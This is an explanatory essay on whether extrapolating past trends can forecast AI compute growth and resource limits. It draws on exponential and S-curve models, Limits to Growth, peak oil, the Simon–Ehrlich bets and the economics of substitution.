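# Whether extrapolating past trends forecasts AI-driven growth and resource limits

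## What does extrapolating a trend mean, and what is being forecast about AI?

Extrapolation means forecasting a quantity by extending the pattern of its past values. If a town gained a thousand people in each of the last ten years, extrapolation gives a forecast of another thousand next year. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) rely on this method because they have decent records of some of the inputs to AI but no well-tested theory of what those inputs will produce.

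One much-used record is of computing power. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, put the growth of the computation that goes into training leading AI models at roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. (Language models drafted most of the review, with people directing and checking. The growth figure goes back to Epoch AI, a research group that compiles such records.)

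At fivefold growth a year, a middle value, training computation would multiply by almost ten million in ten more years. One forecaster concludes that AI will become vastly more capable, since bigger training runs have so far come with better models. Another concludes that the growth has to stop soon, since training takes chips, electricity, text and money, and nobody can multiply all of those by ten million. Both extend the same trend, but the first assumes that capability will keep rising with computation, while the second assumes that supply won't keep up.

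### Exponential growth and the S-curve

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by a constant percentage per period. In symbols, dy/dt = ky, where y is the quantity and k is its growth rate. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies by ten. The doubling time equals ln 2 divided by k and stays the same however large the quantity gets. Fourfold growth a year means a doubling every six months, and sixfold growth means a doubling about every four and a half months. Over five years, fourfold annual growth multiplies the quantity by 1,024 and sixfold growth multiplies it by 7,776.

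An S-curve (also called a sigmoid or logistic curve) starts out exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard equation, dy/dt = k(1 − y/L)y, where L is the ceiling. This is the exponential equation with one extra factor, (1 − y/L). While y is tiny compared with L, that factor is nearly 1 and the curve looks exponential. The curve reaches its inflection point at half the ceiling, and after that each period adds less than the one before.

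Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and at first doubles every year. The equations give these values with no ceiling, with a high one and with a low one:

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| 8 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 804 |

The unlimited curve and the low-ceiling curve differ by about 3% after five years, a gap that modest measurement error would hide. After twelve years they differ by a factor of five.

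More precise data may not show where an S-curve will level off. Sandberg and colleagues construct S-curves that are exactly exponential until they reach half their ceiling, so even infinitely many perfect measurements from the early part would fit every possible ceiling equally well. They also give a realistic case, in which the first buyers of a new technology differ from the later ones, so sales to the first buyers contain no information about how many people will eventually buy it. They find that people who fit S-curves to early data tend to place the inflection point close to the date of their forecast. Their main example is oil. The geologist M. King Hubbert forecast in 1956 that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and others have announced an imminent peak ever since, but production was still trending upward when Sandberg and colleagues wrote.

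But data that cannot show whether there is a ceiling of 1,000 do not favour the exponential either. The same ambiguity arises in AI. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The fitted curve's inflection point is already past. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) argues that models released the same day as the paper refute it.

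### Stocks, flows and prices

A forecast of shortage has to specify what will be short, which can be a stock or a flow. A stock is an amount that exists at one moment, such as all the text people have written so far. A flow is an amount per unit of time, such as the number of AI chips factories make in a year. If users exhaust a stock, growth that depends on it ends. A flow doesn't run out this way, but it limits how much anyone can add each year.

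Exponential growth in use can exhaust even a large stock of a resource quickly. If a stock equals a hundred years of use at this year's rate, and use doubles annually, the stock runs out in the seventh year. A stock ten times larger runs out in the tenth, only three years later. Resource pessimism, the view that growing use of finite resources will soon bring shortage and decline, is persuasive mostly because of this arithmetic, which also explains why large discoveries seldom impress pessimists. But the calculation assumes that use keeps doubling and that nobody adds to the stock in the meantime.

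People do add to known mineral reserves. The economist Julian Simon made this one of his main points against the pessimists in *The Ultimate Resource 2* (1996). In the chapter *Why Are Material-Technical Resource Forecasts So Often Wrong?*, he describes known reserves as a working inventory that mining firms restock as demand grows. Known copper reserves in the United States equalled 40 years of production in 1934. In 1974 they equalled 57 years, although a naive reading of the earlier figure would have predicted that none would be left.

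Simon also doubted that physical quantities measure scarcity, since buyers care about the price of the services a material provides. *The Reserves of Extracted Resources*, by Simon, Weinrauch and Moore, lists four signs to expect if a resource is running short: a rising long-run price, shrinking reserves, a shrinking ratio of reserves to production, and falling production. They treat falling production as weak evidence by itself, since flint production also fell because people had found something better.

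Prices can mislead too, as Simon concedes. The OPEC cartel raised the price of oil in 1973 although the cost of producing it had not changed, and a government that caps a price can hide a shortage, because buyers wait longer instead of paying more. Still, quantity and price can move in opposite directions. *Resource Scarcity*, a set of Penn State course notes, lists several metals whose consumption rose over the 1980s while their prices fell. So a chart of AI's rapidly rising use of electricity or chips is not by itself evidence of scarcity. We would also need to know what buyers pay for them and how long they wait.

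### What forecasters count in AI

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well on its data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). FLOP per second measures a chip's speed, and writers often confuse the two. Inference is running the trained model to produce output. A developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference with every answer, so the total cost of inference grows with the number of users and the length of the answers they request.

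Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads or writes, and a thousand of them make about 800 English words. Forecasters measure both training data and output in tokens. Unlike coal, text can be reused, so a developer who has "run out" of text has no new text left but can still train on the old text again.

Chips differ in speed, so forecasters measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, so a chip with twice that capacity counts as two. The H100-equivalents in the world's data centres are a stock, and those produced each year are a flow.

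All of these are inputs. Researchers usually measure outputs with a benchmark, a fixed set of problems on which they score successive models. Sarma and colleagues report that accuracy on one benchmark, Massive Multitask Language Understanding, rose from about 44% in 2020 to more than 86% for several models by 2024. Scores can't exceed 100%, so they will flatten near the top even if the models' underlying ability keeps improving. An S-curve in a plot of benchmark scores may therefore reflect the test's upper limit rather than a slowdown in ability.

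Forecasting outputs from inputs requires a further extrapolation. Sarma and colleagues describe the best-known regularity, the scaling laws, as a power law in which each doubling of an input such as compute improves performance by a constant fraction. Multiplying compute by ten million therefore multiplies performance by far less than ten million. Capability can also rise while compute stays constant, if algorithmic efficiency (how much capability a given amount of compute yields) improves. The scaling laws are best at predicting a model's error rate on its training task, and Sarma and colleagues call the relation between that error rate and general intelligence unclear.

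### Continuation, limits and adaptation

Forecasters who work from these numbers rely on one of three arguments, or on some mixture.

The continuation argument is that a long-run trend is the best default forecast. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog post on Astral Codex Ten, accepts that every exponential eventually flattens but argues that knowing this doesn't help much, because forecasters keep expecting the flattening too early. United Nations demographers repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters expected the growth of solar power to do the same, but both trends continued. Someone who understands the process behind a trend can do better than the default. For someone who doesn't, the post recommends Lindy's Law, the rule that a process will typically last about as long again as it already has. If a trend is T years old, the chance that it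 survives at least x more years is T/(T + x). Dating the current era of AI from 2019 makes T seven years, which gives a 22% chance that the trend breaks within two years.

That 22% depends on the starting date, and it halves to 11% if the count starts in 2010, as the record of training compute does. The post's author also admits not knowing what the formula's statistical assumption means for AI. The post picks its examples to illustrate plateaus that came late, but forecasts of continued growth have also failed. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts how the historian Henry Adams started from the doubling of coal extraction, derived a "Law of Acceleration" from it in 1904, extended the law to thought, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

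The inventor Ray Kurzweil offers a subtler version. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that each successive technology has a steeper curve than the last, and that together they produce exponential growth. This describes computer hardware reasonably well, but it is hard to test as a general law because any plateau can be explained as the gap before the next curve. Sometimes no new technology follows. Astral Codex Ten's example is the airspeed record, which rose through propellers, turbojets and ramjets, then stalled at about 3,500 km/h because nobody was willing to pay for a successor.

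The limit argument is that growth in the use of something finite must end. Do the Math's *Ruthless Extrapolation* applies this to energy: over a long enough span of history, the whole fossil-fuel age is a blip, with a decline to match the rise. The principle is very hard to deny for physical growth, but it doesn't establish when that growth will end. To say anything about AI in the next ten years, a forecaster has to show which input will limit growth, at what level, and how soon.

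According to the adaptation argument, scarcity raises prices, and high prices lead people to find new supply, use less and switch to substitutes, so the limit moves or stops mattering. In the Penn State notes, the objection to naive limits is that almost any present practice will hit some constraint if extended far enough, and the mistake is in the extrapolation. The continuation argument often relies on the adaptation argument without stating it. A trend may have stayed smooth for many decades because people overcame one obstacle after another, in which case extrapolating it assumes they will overcome the next one.

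### Both sides extrapolate

In Simon's account, resource pessimists and their critics both extrapolate, but they extrapolate different things. *The Amazing Theory of Raw-Material Scarcity*, the opening chapter of his book, describes two methods. An engineer estimates the known physical quantity of a resource, extends the current rate of use into the future, and subtracts the projected use from the known quantity. An economist extends the trend of past costs, after checking whether there is a convincing reason to expect a break and whether there is a reasonable explanation for the trend.

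Simon's optimism comes from the series he chose. An hour's work in the United States has bought more and more copper since 1800. Farming and extraction together fell from nearly half the value of national output in 1890 to 3.7% in 1988, while people lived better and used more materials. He wanted long series because short ones are noisy. Our World in Data makes the same criticism of his ten-year bet with the biologist Paul Ehrlich on raw-material prices, because either man could have won it by luck.

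Bet On It's *Was Julian Simon a Technical Analyst?* addresses the charge that resource optimists infer future prices from past ones, a method they would scoff at in a stock-picker. It replies that the method often works, since one can safely predict from past trends that the general price level will rise over ten years. This is true, but most people who make that prediction also know roughly why prices rise, so the example supports Simon's demand for an explanation more than it supports extending a curve without one. Without an explanation, an optimist who extends a price trend has no better grounds than a pessimist who extends a consumption trend. Fisher and Severini reach a similar view of AI, tracing much of the disagreement among experts to different beliefs about how technology changes over the long term, and less of it to the technology itself.

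Simon said explicitly that his method fails unless past and future belong to "the same statistical universe", meaning that the conditions behind the trend persist. One condition, easy to overlook because it has never varied, is that people do the adapting. They found new ore, designed more efficient engines and thought of substitutes, and the "ultimate resource" of Simon's title is human imagination. Some AI developers now hope to automate such work, starting with AI research. If they succeed, the capacity to adapt could itself start to multiply, and forecasts based on trends from a world of human inventors might be far too cautious.

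Whether people would share in the result is a separate matter. Simon prefers to measure the price of copper in hours of human work, and that price can fall because copper gets cheaper or because wages rise. If machines did the work and wages collapsed, copper could become scarcer for a worker even as the economy produced it more cheaply than ever.

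## How did forecasts of resource shortage since 1968 turn out?

Most of the famous shortages forecast since 1968 did not occur when predicted. People who doubt that AI will run short of chips or electricity can cite this record, but how strongly it supports them depends on why the forecasts failed and whether they failed as completely as people remember.

### The Population Bomb

In 1968, the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb*, which he wrote with his wife Anne. It opens with the sentence "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." Ehrlich predicted that, whatever anyone did, hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s and the world's death rate would rise substantially. He also wrote that India couldn't possibly feed two hundred million more people by 1980.

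Ehrlich produced these numbers without a formal model, by extending population growth and comparing it with a food supply that he expected to fall behind. According to Lynch's reconstruction in *The Origins of Resource Pessimism and its Consequences* (2019), he reasoned that farmland was fixed and that gains in yield looked too small to make up the difference.

Ehrlich died in March 2026. *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died*, a hostile obituary in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, compares the forecast with what followed. World population grew from 3.5 billion in 1968 to 8.3 billion, while the death rate fell from 12 per 1,000 people to 8. The lower death rate is weak evidence by itself, because a young population has few deaths, but life expectancy also rose from 57 years to 73, and calories per person have risen by more than a third since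 the 1960s. In India, the Green Revolution's high-yielding crop varieties, fertiliser and irrigation raised food production so much that people ate better while their number doubled.

Ehrlich later accepted that he had underestimated the Green Revolution, but not that the book was wrong in general. In 2004 he pointed out that 600 million people were still very hungry. That was a real problem, but the book had forecast that the death rate would rise, and it fell.

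### The Limits to Growth

The Club of Rome, an international group worried about the long-run effects of growth, commissioned a study from a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The team published *The Limits to Growth* in 1972. Its computer model, World3, simulates the world from 1900 to 2100 in five linked sectors: population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution.

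*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) describes two feedback loops that drive growth in the model. More people have more children, who become parents 15 to 30 years later. More industrial capital produces more output, part of which goes into more capital. Other relationships hold growth back, including a maximum area of farmland and a finite stock of resources that farms and factories use up.

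In the best-known run, "business as usual", these relationships produce a collapse. As the stock shrinks, extraction takes more and more capital, leaving less for farming, for services such as health care, and for replacing worn-out machines. Industrial output falls, then food production, then population.

The team ran the model under 12 sets of assumptions. In 2021 Herrington, in *Update to limits to growth*, compared four of them with real data, using the versions that the team published in 2004:

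| Scenario | Assumptions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual (BAU) | Historical averages continue | Collapse from resource depletion |
| BAU2 | Twice the resources of BAU | Collapse from pollution |
| Comprehensive technology | BAU2 with exceptionally fast technical progress | Declines as technology gets costlier, but no collapse |
| Stabilised world | The same technology, smaller families, deliberately limited industry | Population and welfare level off |

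Doubling the resources doesn't prevent collapse in the model, because pollution then becomes the binding constraint, the one that limits growth however plentiful everything else is. The main lesson of *The Limits to Growth*, reflected in the plural "Limits", was that easing one limit leaves growth subject to another, so discovering more oil doesn't answer its argument.

The turning points in all of the book's scenario graphs come after 2000, but critics have often claimed that the book predicted that resources would run out by 1990. Herrington traces this claim to a 1972 review and finds that the United Nations Environment Programme repeated it thirty years later.

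The misreading probably comes from a table early in the book, separate from World3, which shows how long known reserves of 19 resources would last. If reserves equal s years of current use and use grows at a rate r, they last ln(1 + rs)/r years. Three of the rows are:

| Resource | Growth in use per year | Years left at constant use | Years left at growing use | The same with five times the reserves |
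|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 2.6% | 420 | 95 | 154 |
| Petroleum | 3.9% | 31 | 20 | 50 |
| Gold | 4.1% | 11 | 9 | 29 |

If these numbers are read as predictions, gold should have run out in 1981 and oil in 1992. The book presented them as arithmetic on stated assumptions. It did, however, forecast that if the trends of the time continued unchanged, growth would reach its limits within a hundred years, or by 2072, most probably followed by a sudden decline in population and industry.

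The economist William Nordhaus objected in 1973 that modelling of this kind amounted to measurement without data. He was criticising *World Dynamics*, by the engineer Jay Forrester, whose model was the basis for World3. Economists would normally use statistics to estimate how, say, birth rates respond to income. Forrester mostly relied on judgement for such relationships, so the output could look precise without any evidence behind it. Allen Kneese and Ronald Riker, of the research institute Resources for the Future, told the US Congress that year that the World3 team had biased the result in advance, because people, factories and pollution could grow exponentially in the model while technology could improve only in steps, if at all. Economists including Robert Solow also objected that the model had no price mechanism.

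The team replied that some of its scenarios assumed technical progress well above the historical rate and still ended in decline. This answers the charge that it ignored technology but doesn't fully answer Kneese and Riker, since compounding growth eventually overtakes even a large improvement.

### World3 against the data

Herrington compared the scenarios with data on ten variables, including population, food, industrial output, pollution and human welfare. One test compared values at the latest date, with a tolerance of 20% for the level and 50% for the rate of change. The other measured the average error since 1990, where the data went back that far, with a tolerance of 20%. BAU2 and comprehensive technology fitted best, and the stabilised world fitted worst. In the two best-fitting scenarios, growth in food, industry and welfare stops within about a decade of the study, but only BAU2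 then collapses.

In earlier comparisons by the physicist Graham Turner, the original business-as-usual scenario, in which the world runs out of resources, had fitted best. That scenario made the book famous, but it no longer fits best. Jørgen Randers, who co-wrote the book, had already concluded that fossil fuels were more plentiful than the scenario assumed and that pollution, especially greenhouse gas, would stop growth instead.

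Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model itself. They varied 35 of its parameters, each at first between half and one and a half times its default, kept the set of values with the smallest error against several decades of data, and repeated the process. The weighted error was 18% lower than for business as usual. The adjusted model still shows overshoot and collapse, but most variables peak higher and a few years later. Its fit is worse than before for food, resources and human welfare.

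Neither study is strong evidence that a collapse is coming. The scenarios are similar during the growth phase, and Herrington notes that they diverge much more after 2020. Data from before 2020 can confirm that the world grew roughly as World3 did, which is to the model's credit, but they do little to test the decline, which is the disputed part. The two studies also rank the scenarios differently. On Nebel and colleagues' measure, the original business as usual scenario fits slightly better than BAU2. Refitting World3's parameters doesn't change its structure, which assumes a finite resource stock and accumulating pollution, so a collapse in the refitted version mainly reflects those assumptions.

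### Peak oil

M. King Hubbert's method assumes that a region's cumulative oil production follows an S-curve that levels off at the total amount that will ever be recovered. Annual production then follows a bell curve and peaks when half of that total has been produced. The method worked well for the United States for a long time. Production peaked in 1970, about when Hubbert had expected, and mostly fell for nearly four decades. Shale drilling then raised it past the old record in the late 2010s.

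Hubbert's forecast that world oil production would peak by 2000 failed, mainly because estimates of recoverable oil kept growing. Lynch, an oil and gas consultant and long-standing opponent of peak oil, collects these estimates. Hubbert raised his own from 1,250 billion barrels in 1956 to 2,000 billion in 1973. The US Geological Survey's estimate doubled from about 1,800 billion in 1982 to 3,600 billion in 2010. The geologist Colin Campbell, whose 1998 article "The End of Cheap Oil" helped revive the subject, raised his estimate four times between 1989 and 2002. Lynch's tone needs some discounting given his position, but anyone can check the figures.

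The last prominent forecast of this kind came from Matthew Simmons, an investment banker to the energy industry. In *Twilight in the Desert* (2005) he used engineers' papers on ageing Saudi oil fields to argue that the country's output was near its peak. He also bet the journalist John Tierney $5,000 that oil would average at least $200 a barrel in 2010, in 2005 dollars. It averaged about $80, so he lost badly. He was right that oil would not stay cheap, since $80 was far above the $12 of early 1999.

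### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

In the most famous test of resource pessimism, Julian Simon offered in 1980 to bet $10,000 that raw materials would not get more expensive in the long run, and let his opponents choose the materials and the date. Ehrlich and his colleagues John Harte and John Holdren accepted. They picked copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought $200 worth of each on paper at the prices of 29 September 1980. Simon would pay them the difference if the basket was worth more than $1,000 ten years later, adjusted for inflation, and they would pay him the difference if it was worth less.

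World population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, yet after inflation all five metals got cheaper, tin and tungsten by more than half. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07 because the basket had lost about 58% of its value.

The terms favoured Ehrlich. A price can't fall below zero, so his side could lose at most $1,000, while Simon's possible loss had no limit. *Better lucky than good* (Emmett and Grabowski, 2022) treats the bet as a short sale, in which Simon sold metals he didn't own and hoped to buy them back at a lower price. On that analysis, he should have insisted on a much broader basket, where the effects of chance events in single markets tend to cancel out. Ehrlich would also have lost a bet on a broader basket.

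Ehrlich dismissed the loss. In a column, Donella Meadows, lead author of *The Limits to Growth*, reports that he compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says, as he passes the tenth floor, that things are going well so far. She also describes an argument that Ehrlich bet on the wrong measure, because prices may barely reflect depletion until very late. Ore grades, or the capital needed to produce a tonne of metal, would measure depletion more directly.

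Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, reran the bet for every starting year from 1900 to 1998, using equal dollar amounts of the same five metals and adjusting for consumer price inflation. Simon would have won only 38.4% of these 99 ten-year bets. Ehrlich's side would have gained 12.8% on average, and 1980 to 1990 was among its 15 worst decades. Over 25-year periods, Ehrlich would have won 59.5% of the time.

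This shows that Simon was lucky in his decade, but it is weaker evidence that metals generally get scarcer. The 99 periods overlap, so they contain only about ten separate decades, and a single boom counts many times. In Kiel and colleagues' 2009 working paper, which stops a year earlier, the average gain is 10.5%, so adding the decade that ended in 2008 moved the average by more than two percentage points.

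The average gain also overstates the trend. If a metal's price doubles in one decade and halves in the next, it ends where it began, but the two bets on it show a gain of 100% and a loss of 50%, which average to a gain of 25%. If the basket had risen by 12.8% a decade, compounding would give about 35% over 25 years, but Kiel and colleagues' figure for 25 years is 15%.

Results over longer periods are mixed and depend on the start and end dates. An earlier study by McClintick and Emmett found that Simon would have won by large margins in five of the ten decades of the twentieth century, and would also have won a bet over the whole century. The economist Mark Perry found a clear downward trend in a broad commodity index from 1934 to 2013. But the investor Jeremy Grantham pointed out that if the original bet had run until 2011, Simon would have lost on four of the five metals. All three comparisons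 adjust for consumer price inflation. Simon preferred to measure prices in hours of work, which gives results more favorable to him.

### The bet Simon declined

In May 1995 Simon challenged environmentalists to name any trend in material human welfare that would get worse. According to The Scientist, Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered in reply to bet $1,000 on each of 15 trends. They predicted, among other things, that 2002–2004 would be warmer than 1992–1994, carbon dioxide in the air would increase, cropland, firewood, rice and wheat per person would decline, AIDS deaths would rise, and the gap between rich and poor would widen.

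Simon refused. He said it was as if he had predicted better performances at the next Olympics and been asked to bet on the condition of the track.

Simon would have lost. Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021), in *Care to Wager Again?*, assessed all 15 trends and gave 11 to Ehrlich and Schneider and one to Simon, and judged three too uncertain to call. They sympathise with Simon, which makes their count more believable. Later data narrow the score to nine against three, partly because AIDS deaths fell after their peak.

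They reply that the list measured the wrong things. Some items would favor Ehrlich even in a world improving as Simon expected. People burn less firewood as they get richer, and cropland per person falls whenever population grows faster than farmland, even if harvests are rising. Simon does much better on the indicators he had said he would accept. *Truth Serum*, a post on the blog Bet On It, quotes their figures, in which life expectancy rose by 2.6 years between 1994 and 2004 and by almost four more by 2018, and fish consumption per person rose once farmed fish are included. Of the indicators they checked, only skin cancer favored Ehrlich.

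The reply works for firewood and cropland, but not for carbon dioxide and temperature, whose damage to welfare may arrive decades later. Each side had proposed measures on which it expected to win, and each was mostly right about its own, since people lived longer and the climate warmed.

Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026), written by a friend of thirty years, uses this difference to argue that Ehrlich was right in the end. Ehrlich told the friend that in 1980 he hadn't known enough economics to understand how markets push commodity prices down. He later came to think that the important shortages were in public goods such as clean air and a stable climate, which nobody buys or sells, so no rising price prompts anyone to look for a substitute.

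Ehrlich was right about more than his critics allow. The claim in *Reason* that none of his prophecies of doom came true is hard to reconcile with a count by scholars on Simon's side, which favored Ehrlich 11 to 1, although the 15 claims they assessed were much milder than the famines he forecast in 1968. The distinction between public goods and market goods can't excuse the famine forecasts in *The Population Bomb*, because food has a price and a market. The historian Paul Sabin concluded that neither man's vision can stand alone. Desrochers and Geloso, reviewing his book, object that he sought a middle ground between mutually exclusive positions. The positions are mutually exclusive on the price of copper, but someone can consistently agree with Simon about copper and with Ehrlich about carbon dioxide.

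### Why the forecasts failed

**Some forecasts treated reserves as a fixed stock.** For oil, *The Limits to Growth* used 455 billion barrels, the figure for proved reserves, which are oil that companies have already found and can extract at a profit. Lynch puts that at about a fifth of what experts of the time thought recoverable. By 2019 the world had pumped 1.1 trillion barrels since the book appeared and still had 1.7 trillion in reserves. Together these exceed the book's optimistic case, which was five times the original figure. Companies now recover about 35% of the oil in a field, up from 10% in the early twentieth century. Peak-oil forecasters made a similar mistake with better numbers. For coal, however, Lynch's figure for today's reserves is less than a quarter of the amount in the book.

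Ehrlich extrapolated population growth but not the growth in harvests. American wheat yields had been rising by 2.8% a year since the Second World War, fast enough to double in 25 years, and those data were available in 1968. They didn't guarantee that Indian yields would rise as fast, but they showed what farmers could do. Families also responded, by having fewer children, and fertility is now below replacement level in more than half of all countries. Ehrlich's mistake was to extrapolate selectively, and he would have done better to extend both the population and harvest trends.

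Both pessimists and optimists have extrapolated from short runs of prices. Ehrlich's five metals had become more expensive between 1950 and 1975, which must have made them look like a safe choice. *The Limits to Growth* cited a 500% rise in the price of mercury over 20 years as a sign of things to come. In 1999, after more than a decade of mostly moderate oil prices, *The Economist* asked in a headline whether oil would soon cost $5 a barrel. By January 2010 it cost $81. Simon bet in 1996 that timber would get cheaper over five years, but he paid up after one year.

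Forecasters themselves prefer the explanation that they set the date too early. In 1990 Ehrlich still thought that metal prices would rise eventually. Lynch compares such defences to that of the sixteenth-century London astrologers who, when the Thames failed to flood, found an error in their sums and moved the predicted date a hundred years later. The comparison is fair for anyone who keeps moving the date, and a forecast without a date can't fail. It is less fair for World3, whose declines were never due before 2000 and are due about now in the better-fitting scenarios.

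Underestimating a stock matters less when use grows faster, because the extra stock is used up sooner. In the 1972 table, oil use grew by 3.9% a year, and assuming five times the reserves postponed exhaustion by 30 years, which was enough time to develop deep-water drilling. If use of a fixed stock quadrupled every year, the low end of the range for growth in AI training compute, five times the stock would postpone exhaustion by only about 14 months.

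## Why do shortages often ease, and when do they not?

Forecasters who expected famine and dry oil wells mostly left out how people respond to scarcity. Julian Simon argued in *The Ultimate Resource* that a shortage prompts people to search for remedies, and that the search usually leaves them better off than if the shortage had never happened.

### From shortage to lower prices

Suppose demand for copper grows faster than supply, so the price rises. Builders use thinner wire or switch to aluminium, and scrap dealers collect more old pipe. Mining firms work ore that was unprofitable at the old price and look for new deposits. Inventors try to extract copper more cheaply or to do without it, as telephone companies did when they replaced copper cable with glass fibre. Most inventors fail at their own expense, as Simon admitted, but a few succeed, and in the end copper costs less than it did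 before the shortage.

That last step is the boldest. Using less copper and opening poorer mines would normally bring the price only part of the way back down, because firms close a poor mine once the price drops below the cost of working it. For copper to end up cheaper than before, people have to learn something they can keep using after the shortage ends. Simon thought they usually do, but he didn't claim to have proved it. In *Population Growth, Natural Resources, and Future Generations* he grants that, in theory, a larger population could make energy either scarcer or more plentiful in the long run, and he relies on the record of falling prices to choose between them, so his claim that prices end lower is itself an extrapolation.

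In the same chapter, Simon calls oil at $50 a barrel, in 1992 dollars, very unlikely, and adds that even this price would hardly affect living standards. Adjusted for inflation, oil cost more than that in 2008 and again from 2011 to 2014. The world economy kept growing in the second period, so his claim about living standards held up better than his price forecast.

### Why Simon wanted more people

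Simon called human ingenuity the ultimate resource because every other resource depends on it. Copper ore is just rock to people who don't know how to smelt it. A larger population uses more copper, which brings shortages on sooner, but it also has more people to think of a remedy.

The idea dates back to at least 1682, when William Petty wrote that one "ingenious curious man" is more likely to turn up among 4 million people than among 400 (quoted in *Population's Effects on Technology and Productivity*, another chapter of Simon's book). Kremer (1993) gives the modern version, which depends on technology being nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others. A better smelting method can cut costs at every smelter in the world. More inventors therefore mean more ideas for everyone, even if no inventor is more productive than before.

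One objection is that China and India had the most people for centuries but did not lead the world in technology. Simon replied that poor countries can educate fewer of their people, and he followed David Hume in blaming China's long stagnation on despotism, which left people little freedom to experiment or to profit from a discovery. Simon concedes a lot here, because if schooling and institutions matter so much, population size is a poor measure of the ultimate resource.

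*The Ultimate Resource is Peaking*, a working paper from the Center for Global Development, accepts Simon's theory but draws a gloomier conclusion. The world is producing fewer potential innovators, researchers are getting older, and each one seems to discover less. By Simon's reasoning, adaptation should therefore slow unless machines take over some of the research.

### Hotelling's rule

Prices can rise long before a resource runs out, because owners look ahead. The economist Harold Hotelling worked out in 1931 how fast they should rise. Someone who owns a barrel of oil can sell it now and invest the money, or leave it in the ground and sell it later. If owners expect the profit on a barrel to grow more slowly than money in the bank, they all want to sell now, which pushes today's price down. If they expect it to grow faster, they hold their oil back and today's price goes up. The market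 settles when the profit per barrel grows at exactly the rate of interest:

N(t) = N(0) × (1 + r)^t

Here N is the net price (the selling price minus the extraction cost), r is the interest rate and t is the number of years. At 5% interest, the net price doubles about every 14 years. The rising price gradually discourages use, so owners who care only about their own profit end up rationing the stock over time.

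Observed prices often depart from this path, partly because the rule applies to the net price, while buyers pay the full price. Suppose a tonne of ore sells for $100 and costs $80 to extract. After 14 years the net price has risen from $20 to $40, but if better machinery has cut the cost to $50, the ore now sells for $90. Hotelling also assumed that owners know the size of the stock. When prospectors find more, the net price drops. A cartel can raise the price by withholding supply, while owners who fear that a government will seize their wells pump as fast as they can.

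The ore example also weakens Simon's case for judging scarcity by price. The price fell by a tenth even though the part of it that reflects scarcity doubled. If extraction costs stop falling, the price will start to rise, and a forecaster could not have predicted that from the earlier price trend.

### How easily one input replaces another

Whether a shortage does serious harm depends largely on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If material becomes 1% more expensive relative to machinery and firms respond by using 2% less material per machine, the elasticity is 2.

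Imagine a factory that makes 100 units of output from 100 units of machinery (K) and 100 units of material (R). Then the supply of material falls to 10 units. With the production functions that economists normally use, the damage looks like this:

| Elasticity | Output equals | Output after the shortage | Machinery needed to get back to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (½√K + ½√R)² | 43 | 284 |
| 1 | √(KR) | 32 | 1,000 |
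| 0.5 | 2KR/(K + R) | 18 | No amount is enough |

At an elasticity of 2, the factory recovers by nearly tripling its machinery, and it could produce something with no material at all. At 0.5, it can never make more than 20 units from 10 units of material, however many machines it buys. When the elasticity is above 1, a scarce input also takes a shrinking share of the budget as its price rises, because buyers move away from it quickly. When it is below 1, that share grows, and everything else the firm owns becomes less useful without the scarce input.

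Elasticities also change with time. A bakery can't switch from gas to electric ovens this week, but it can over a few years. A month-long shortage can therefore have very different effects from a decade-long shortage of the same input.

### From whale oil to kerosene

In the early nineteenth century sperm oil, from sperm whales, was a prized lamp fuel. Kaiser, in *The transition from whale oil to petroleum*, collects yearly figures for it and for American crude oil:

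| Year | Sperm oil (million gallons) | Price per gallon (2007 dollars) | Crude oil (million gallons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 5.3 | $17.50 | – |
| 1855 | 2.3 | $42.19 | – |
| 1858 | 2.6 | $30.25 | – |
| 1859 | 2.9 | $34.06 | 0.08 |
| 1862 | 1.8 | $29.08 | 128 |
| 1896 | 0.5 | $9.76 | 2,560 |

Between 1843 and 1855 whalers' landings of sperm oil fell by more than half, and its price more than doubled. Drillers struck oil in Pennsylvania in 1859. Early refiners turned only about 5–10% of crude into kerosene, but at that rate the crude produced in 1862 would yield 6–13 million gallons, more than the 5.3 million gallons of sperm oil landed in the whalers' best year. Better refining and transport then cut the price of kerosene from 58 cents a gallon in 1865 to 26 cents in 1870, according to Simon's chapter *When Will We Run Out of Oil?*, so middle-class families could afford to light their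 homes. By 1896 sperm oil cost little more than half as much as in 1843, although whalers landed less than a tenth as much of it.

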